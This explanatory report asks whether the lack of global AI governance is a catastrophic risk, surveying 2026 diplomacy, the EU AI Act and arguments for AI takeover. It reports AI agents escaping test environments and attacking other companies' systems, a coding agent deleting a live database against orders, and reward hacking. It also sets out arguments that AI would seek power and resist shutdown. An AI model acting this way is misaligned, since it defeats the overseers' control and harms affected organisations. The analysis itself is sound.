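# Is the absence of global AI governance a catastrophic risk, and can we rely on AI being benign by default?

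## What does it mean to call missing governance a catastrophic risk?

Global AI governance means the rules, institutions and checks on artificial intelligence (AI) that bind or coordinate several countries, including the leading AI powers. At the end of 2026, treaties and talks cover parts of the field and leave the rest to companies and national governments. Some people argue that without common rules, humanity may lose control of advanced AI and may not survive. Others expect AI to be safe without such rules, or trust companies, markets and national governments to contain any harm it does.

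The absence of global AI governance is a catastrophic risk only if advanced AI is dangerous and international rules would make it less so. People often argue these two claims as if they were one, but someone can accept the danger and still think treaties would be useless against it, or doubt the danger and still want rules for the sake of trade or privacy.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, such as mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Researchers disagree about how large the harm must be. Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the proposed thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, written for the United Nations disaster office. The most widely used comes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who set it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Later authors raised it to a tenth of the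 world's population, and one group to a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. All these figures are somewhat arbitrary, but the choice affects which events count as catastrophes. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) puts the toll of COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million deaths. The pandemic may therefore have met Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold, but its toll was far below the 800 million or so deaths that a tenth of humanity would mean.

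An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most writers treat it as the extreme end of catastrophic risk. The two also differ in kind, because survivors can recover and learn from a lesser catastrophe, while an existential disaster can happen only once.

### Losing control, and by how much

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems without unacceptable losses. Misalignment could cause it, but so could an ordinary malfunction. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore expect some danger to remain even if alignment is solved.

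Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a consensus review by experts from many countries, applies the term only where there is "no clear path to regaining control". In one case, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after its user had forbidden any changes. Read literally, the European definition covers this case, but the report's does not, because people regained control at once.

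Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works to see what authors describe when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 had an outcome concrete enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They assessed the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as a proxy for both, and produced a scale with three degrees of loss of control.

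| Degree | What happens | Where it lies | Example | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which people can easily stop | Below about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold from a US government risk assessment | An AI agent buys an item when the user asked it only to find the cheapest option | 0 |
| Bounded | Great damage, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the two other degrees | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal | 8 |
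| Strict | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction | 4 |

The counts in the last column describe a literature and don't measure likelihood. The method also has a weakness, which its inventors partly concede. They used the same dollar figure for each scenario's severity and persistence, so the two axes measure the same thing, and the scale has no proper place for an event that hurts few people but that nobody can stop. The vocabulary is still useful and fits the ordinary sense of "loss of control", because Stix and colleagues reserve that term for the bounded and strict degrees and class a chatbot that breaks a rule but stops when told to as a deviation.

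Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, adopt the same graded view and add that people can lose control slowly, without any single event, as they find AI agents useful, check the agents' work less and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Stix and colleagues exclude this slow loss of control as too uncertain for their method, so their scale probably understates the range of what could go wrong.

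A strict loss of control makes this an international issue because it could begin in one country and would reach all of them. Every government therefore has an interest in what developers do abroad, including governments with no AI industry.

### Hazards and risk factors

Disaster researchers distinguish hazards from risk factors. A hazard, as Stauffer and colleagues use the term, is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, destruction or disruption. A risk factor causes no harm itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to stop. The Los Angeles Review of Books, introducing an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord about his book *The Precipice*, similarly describes risk factors as things that would not wipe out humanity but could leave it more vulnerable to threats that might.

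Missing governance can only be a risk factor. No one dies of an unsigned treaty.

The response to one asteroid shows how a hazard and its governance fit together. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), Romana Kofler of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs recounts how an international warning network dealt with the asteroid 2024 YR4. In January 2025 the network put the chance of an impact with Earth at 1.3 percent, above the 1 percent that triggers a formal notice, and the UN office alerted every member state. The estimate rose to 3.1 percent, then fell to 0.004 percent by late February. The asteroid was the hazard, and its orbit would have been the same without the network. The network affects how early governments hear of a threat and whether they can act on it. They may now be able to act, since a NASA spacecraft struck a small asteroid in 2022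 and shortened its orbital period by about 33 minutes.

A world without the network would run a higher risk only if an asteroid is actually on course for Earth and a warning would help. The same two conditions apply to AI, but the case for rules is stronger because developers, unlike asteroids, respond to regulation. AI governance could improve the response to a hazard and also reduce the hazard itself, by changing which systems companies build and how they test them.

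The absence of global governance is a risk to the extent that catastrophe is more likely without governance than with it. Nobody has settled figures for either probability, but we can still reject arguments that show only that AI is dangerous or that rules are missing. The comparison must also be with governance that countries could plausibly agree on and enforce, because any real arrangement would look reckless compared with a perfect treaty. A clumsy treaty that slows careful developers and leaves careless ones alone might even be more dangerous than no treaty.

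Researchers who study global catastrophe have included weak institutions in their models for some time. Sundaram and Mani give the standard formula, in which risk equals hazard multiplied by vulnerability. They also describe a 2018 framework by Shahar Avin and colleagues, which divides a catastrophe into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the harm, and a failure to prevent or mitigate it. For a large asteroid, these would be the food supply, the dust cloud, and the lack of any means of deflection. Missing or weak governance belongs in the third category.

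Because hazard and vulnerability are multiplied, there is no risk if the hazard is zero, however great the vulnerability. Those who expect AI to be benign are in effect saying that the hazard is zero or close to it. How AI fits into such schemes is also unsettled. Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN list of 302 hazards and identified 10 that could escalate to a global scale. AI was not among them, but they added it separately, alongside climate change, as a process that can create or amplify other hazards.

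### Three meanings of "benign by default"

The phrase "benign by default" covers at least three claims, and they differ a good deal in what they would imply for global rules.

The boldest claim is that AI will be safe with no special effort from anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cite authors who think that machines will have no particular motive to act against people, and mention the view that superior intelligence inevitably leads to more moral behaviour. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.) If this claim is true, rules against loss of control are unnecessary, whether global or national. Rules against misuse would still be useful, because an entirely obedient system could serve an aggressive army, and Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGI might give overwhelming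 military, economic or political power to whoever controls it.

More often people mean that AI will be safe enough with the effort that commercial developers make anyway, because unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits. This would also make global rules unnecessary, but only if every frontier developer, meaning every company or state that builds the most capable models of its time, makes that effort and increases it as the models improve. Sotala and Yampolskiy say people often forget that making only some AGIs safe is not enough; most of them, perhaps nearly all, must be safe or unable to do much harm. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one with a powerful enough system may decide the outcome. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, cite a 2017 survey in which 15 of 45 projects aimed at human-level AI took a direct part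 in safety research. The survey is too old to tell us much about today's leading developers, but it does show that those who try to build such systems do not automatically work on safety. If most developers take care and a few do not, that is an argument for rules that reach those few.

The most modest claim is that AI will sometimes fail but the harm will be manageable. Any number of deviations would be consistent with this. Bounded losses of control might not be, depending on what counts as manageable. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced would cost about $30 billion, and the bounded group includes engineered pandemics and a large war. If such a pandemic were contained after tens of millions of deaths, it would have been managed in one sense, but it would still be a catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's measure. Global rules would be unnecessary only if the harm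 stayed well below that level and each country could contain it alone. If stopping a system meant shutting down servers in several countries at once, containment would itself require international coordination.

### The option of doing nothing

People have argued against acting on AI risk for about as long as others have worried about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of researchers' proposed responses to the risk from AGI lists "do nothing" first among its measures for society and gives the reasons people had offered for it. Some thought AGI was too distant to deserve attention, and a few called the discussion a distraction from more immediate threats. Others accepted that AGI would come but thought it no more dangerous than other technologies, or argued that AI far beyond human ability was impossible. A small number wrote that it would not matter if machines replaced humanity.

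Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that ignoring the risk requires being confident of at least one of four propositions: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that very little effective work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. Only the belief that AGI poses no major risk is a belief that AI is benign. The belief about effective work concerns the other half of the question, whether action would change anything, so someone who holds it can regard AI as deadly and still see no point in a treaty.

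They rejected all four. On timing, they argued that experts disagreed too widely for anyone to be confident that AGI was near or that it was far off. They added that people generally think civilisation-threatening asteroid impacts are worth studying, although even a high estimate of their frequency implies a chance of less than 0.1 percent per century. Remoteness is the reason that has held up worst since then, and in June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that an AI system operating outside human control with catastrophic consequences was "no longer a thought experiment". People still give the other reasons for inaction, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts a much longer collection of such reasons into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous.

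Sotala and Yampolskiy considered regulation among the more promising medium-term responses, but thought it unlikely to come soon because most academics did not then take AGI seriously as a threat. In a 2019 study for the Global Challenges Foundation, Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covered climate change and nuclear weapons, usually with weak enforcement, but did not directly govern the development of high-level machine intelligence, their term for roughly what others call AGI.

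The Foundation's 2026 report makes that point only in part. It has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids, but none on loss of control over general-purpose AI. In the military chapter, the political scientist Denise Garcia treats missing governance as a risk factor. She argues that ungoverned military AI could lower the threshold for conflict and leave commanders too little time to think, and that secrecy about such systems encourages all sides to assume the worst. In the conclusion, the Foundation's staff name ineffective governance, weak accountability and a lack of multilateral coordination as problems common to most of the risks they cover. This conclusion is unsurprising, since the Foundation exists to promote better global governance, and the report doesn't estimate how much safer the world would be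 with the rules it recommends. The report supports the claim that missing rules make war fought with AI more dangerous, but it offers no evidence on whether they make people more likely to lose control of AI in general.

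## What international rules for advanced AI exist at the end of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of the most capable models, and the presidents of the United States and China discussed AI at two summits. None of this has yet produced a published rule that limits what a developer may build. The closest is a European law, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce against makers of general-purpose models since August.

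Global governance of AI partly exists, and four tests help show how much is missing: whether an arrangement is binding, whether it covers the leading AI powers (the US and China), whether it addresses loss of control, and whether anyone can check compliance. An arrangement that fails one of these tests may do little to reduce the danger. For example, a binding rule without the US and China would leave most frontier development unchanged, and a promise that nobody can check gives a suspicious rival little reason to hold back.

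Earlier efforts have not produced binding global rules for advanced AI. The AI summits that Britain, South Korea and France organised led only to non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. A Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China took no part in the negotiations.

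### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council can adopt resolutions that every UN member must follow, which makes it the strongest international body to have taken up AI. It first met to discuss AI's risks in 2023 (*AI leaders to brief UN*, The Straits Times). On 23 September 2026 it heard from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

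Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Altman's requests overlapped with these. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

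Most of these measures would show what models can do and what has already gone wrong. They would help governments notice a loss of control sooner but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Altman went further in one respect by saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That would be a real limit on development if someone other than the companies judged the evidence.

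The United States rejected any new global structure. *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so the Council and similar bodies should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (The Indian Express). This is a fair objection to diplomats writing detailed technical rules now, but a weaker one to Amodei's requests, because shared testing and incident reports could help governments understand the technology.

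China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more favourable. He called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He warned against "digital hegemony", said countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and urged them to promote open-source models. These positions are compatible with a treaty but do not commit China to one. Open-source models make some kinds of control harder, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

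Britain wants to take the matter to the G20, a forum of large economies that it will lead in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes both the US and China, so it would pass the test of coverage, but it cannot bind its members. Britain would also need agreement from the American government, which has just rejected the idea.

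The Council may not be the place for such rules. A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, complained in IPS Journal that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, was the only outside expert who did not come from industry. Many members also said that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The US and China could each veto any resolution.

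### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for international oversight. Its 22 first signatories represent 20 countries, not the 22 often given in news reports, because two are Finnish leaders and one is the president of the European Commission. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The appeal remains open to others.

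The leaders call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

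On paper, this appeal comes closest to passing all four tests, because it aims at human control, verification and worldwide membership. But the signatories have promised very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. The request for mandatory tests is also addressed to companies, but only governments can make tests mandatory for every company. The signatories could have promised to do so in their own countries.

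Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers a similar body within the UN, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, as InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, unlike proposals for a treaty to slow or prohibit superintelligence. Stubb hopes that the US and China will join later, which the milder text makes easier.

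Critics wanted more, including Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme technological risks. He welcomed the week's calls for coordination, but in his *Statement* (2026) he urged every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

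According to the commentary in IPS Journal, governments designing an agency should first decide what it must do and then give it the money and expertise. One model is the OECD's convention against bribery, under which technical staff assess each country and members approve the result by consensus minus one, so a country that fails its assessment cannot block the finding alone. Deciding whom to send is harder. Committees of banking supervisors work because their members do roughly the same job at home, but few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

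### What the United States and China have agreed

Officials from the two countries had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel was a weak basis for long-term restraint because one election could end it. It did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

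Donald Trump and Xi Jinping restarted talks on AI at a summit in Washington in late September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

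The channel could prevent a disaster in which one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if an AI agent from one country accidentally got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to show that it had not ordered an attack. A direct line would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if both sides agreed when to use it. Neither statement defines an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

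Trump ruled out a slowdown on the day the summit's results came out, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports his reason, which was that the US leads China by at least a year and does not want to open up its work. His reluctance to open up that work may matter as much as his refusal to slow down, because the two countries can check an agreement only if each discloses something to the other or to an inspector.

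The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less certain, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention a military rule.

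Even if both presidents regard the rule as settled, it is hard to know what it forbids. Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, AI could still choose every target. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Monitoring would be difficult under any wording, because a country under attack can see the missile but not whether an officer approved the launch.

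On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. At the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, he had repeated that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

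These statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies and to rules that would slow American companies, but not to a bargain with Xi. In that case, a deal between the two governments is a more likely route to global rules than a UN agency. Their rivalry would still be an obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

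### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025: a forum for governments to discuss AI, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Neither body can give orders to governments or companies. In its first thematic brief, in September 2026, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face.

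The panel may still be useful. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is are unlikely to agree on costly limits, and a shared account of the evidence could narrow the disagreement. But the companies hold much of that evidence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but they are free to decline.

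### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law in 27 countries and applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. Article 55 requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risk to assess and reduce those risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as KultureGeek reported in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

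The Act also addresses loss of control through the code of practice discussed earlier, which defines the term broadly. The code is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet their legal duties, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Those two companies may become the first serious test of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them over the agents that escaped test environments in the summer and attacked other organisations' systems. Its sources said the decision could come in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and it is still assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November.

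The Act may not cover the agents' escapes, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. In October, a Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is in testing, but that they take effect if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The companies may well contest this reading in court.

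If it prevails, the law will apply to an escaped model, but perhaps only after the escape. That is adequate for a bounded loss of control, after which a large fine may lead the whole industry to be more careful, but it does not help with a strict one. The Act may also not cover a developer that never offers its model in Europe, and it exempts military systems.

### What is missing

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Does it cover the US and China? | Does it address loss of control? | Can anyone check compliance? |
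|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council meeting | No, it was a discussion | Both have a seat and a veto | Yes, in speeches | There is nothing to check |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | No | No | Yes | It proposes verification but gives no method |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | They commit the two sides only to talk | Yes | Perhaps, depending on what counts as an incident | No published method |
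| Shenzhen understanding | No written text | Yes | Only in military decisions | No published method |
| UN scientific panel | No, it advises | It informs all UN members | Yes, as a subject of study | There is nothing to check |
| EU AI Act | Yes | It covers their companies in the EU market, but neither government | Yes | Yes, though its reach over models in testing is in dispute |

On the first test, the rules lack a binding limit on frontier development outside Europe. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in 2026 that such limits may become possible only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms of nuclear safety, and the financial crash of 2008 led to stricter rules for banks, although experts had understood both risks for years. The events of 2026 fit this pattern so far. The summer's escapes were alarming but caused limited damage, and governments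 responded with appeals, a communication channel and requests for information. A larger accident might produce a treaty, but waiting for such an accident means relying on the world being able to recover from it. Chatham House also warns that rules made in a crisis are often bad.

No international text that sets limits on developers has both American and Chinese signatures. Chatham House says the US has no incentive to accept international constraints because it hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it wishes. That explanation is incomplete, because American law cannot make Chinese laboratories careful, and Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems. The US therefore has something to gain from mutual limits, even if its present government thinks keeping its lead is worth more. Other countries have little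 leverage, since many depend on the US or China for the technology and care more about access than strict rules.

Nobody has agreed on when the risk of losing control of a model makes it too dangerous to develop further, or on what its developer must do then. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal mentions thresholds, but only as a reason for states to meet. The American and Chinese governments have addressed accidents and the use of AI in war, but neither has accepted a duty to show, before its companies build a more capable system, that they can stop the one they have.

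Checking compliance would take inspectors with a right of access, and only the EU has anything similar. Most regulators rely on what developers report or agree to show them, and have far fewer resources than the developers do. When Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the large private laboratories spend in a week. Chatham House also thinks that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes. Access to weights is less of a problem where Chinese developers already publish them, but published weights reveal little about how a model was trained or what its developers are building next.

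## How could advanced AI lead to loss of human control or extinction?

Writers on AI risk describe two ways humans could lose control. In the sudden one, a highly capable system takes power before anyone can stop it. In the gradual one, companies and governments hand over work and decisions to AI until people have little influence left, without any system seizing power. Either could happen without causing extinction, so the claim that AI would cause extinction needs a separate argument.

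The best-known case for the sudden route is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case at essay length. It comes down to four premises:

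1. AI becomes able to outmanoeuvre people.
2. Its goals are not reliably the ones its developers intended.
3. Most goals give it reasons to gather resources and to keep people from stopping it.
4. People notice too late or cannot respond.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a longer version, which Thorstad (2026) reproduces in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. It has separate premises for two assumptions that are implicit in this list: that such systems will be feasible, and that developers will have strong incentives to build them.

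Doubts about the premises add up quickly. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act soon and aggressively. To reach that figure by this argument alone, they need an average of more than 97 percent for each premise, so showing that each is plausible is not enough.

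### 1. AI becomes able to outmanoeuvre people

MIRI expects AI to overtake people because human ability is not a natural limit for machines. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without training on any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. MIRI suggests thinking of superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, so that each does about two hundred years of thinking every week.

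Winning a conflict takes more than thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast an AI thinks, but expects a fast thinker to find ways to need fewer of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that intelligence is different from resources and coordination, and that an autonomous system would also need access to the outside world and a way to keep itself running. Go is a poor guide to such a conflict because both players see the whole board and neither has to manufacture anything.

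The premise is most convincing for anything that happens on computers. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that, according to the head of the US National Security Agency, Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The premise is less convincing where an AI would need laboratories, machinery or years of human cooperation, although the AI might hire or deceive people to get them.

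An international rule could target this premise more directly than the others, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes such a rule. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted amount. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

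Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time by getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, but research is harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. The restrictions would also need to cover nearly everyone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

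### 2. Its goals are not reliably the intended ones

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Many people expect a very intelligent machine to realise that a cruel or pointless goal is not worth pursuing, but the thesis implies that it might not. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed that moral facts might exist and that a fully rational being might act on them, but argued that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to respond to such facts.

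In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person could work out how to make a great many cubes. A machine could do the same calculations and choose its actions directly by how many cubes they would produce. It might know enough about ethics to pass an exam, but it would not use that knowledge to decide what to do.

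The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often treat it as evidence of what is likely. This is a fair criticism of careless uses, though not of Bostrom or of Yudkowsky and Soares, who all say that the thesis does not establish how hard it is to give an AI system a particular goal. The thesis implies that we cannot count on intelligence to produce good goals, but whether developers will produce bad ones depends on how they train their systems.

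Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. This can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a simulated gardener that learned to put a bucket over its head after researchers rewarded it for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. In other cases the score is right, but the system learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. When an agent that had learned to open chests with keys was later in surroundings full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

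MIRI thinks the second kind of failure is the deeper problem and compares it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but what they acquired was a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well before junk food existed.

Thorstad accepts that developers will probably build AI with somewhat wrong goals, but argues that a catastrophe requires extremely wrong ones. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of power, or so much weight to something else that nothing could offset it. He argues that no known example of misalignment is close to this extreme, and that many come from very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone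 tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith adds that models learn concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives.

MIRI responds to such examples by arguing that a system can answer ethical questions correctly without having the right values. A system waiting for a chance to take power would have refused in the same words, so asking Thorstad's question cannot show whether a system has the right values. The refusal is not evidence of danger either, because both sides predict it. The evidence makes some misalignment very likely but does not show whether it would be extreme enough for the rest of the argument to hold.

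Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so no treaty can specify how to do it. A treaty could give researchers more time, and MIRI thinks they may need several generations. It could also make every developer adopt a solution once one exists. As Miotti points out, even if one scientist solved the problem, another company or country could go ahead without the solution.

### 3. Most goals give reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown

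Instrumental convergence, as Bostrom defines it, means that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI system's intermediate aims may be easier to predict than its final ones, just as drivers with different destinations all have to stop for fuel. One such aim is staying in operation, since a machine that is off cannot make cubes or cure cancer. Another is keeping its present goals, because an agent with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. More resources and better technology also help with almost any goal.

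On this view, the danger comes from indifference. A superintelligence could find people in its way without hating them or fearing death. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would compete with the first for resources. The first would have a reason to prevent this, and perhaps to act early, since it would not control when the rival appeared.

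Power is useful for many goals because it keeps options open. Suppose an agent could bring about any of three outcomes. We know nothing about its goals, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. One action keeps all three possible, and another commits the agent to the first. Keeping all three possible is better for two-thirds of the goals the agent might have and worse for none. With a hundred outcomes, it is better for 99 percent.

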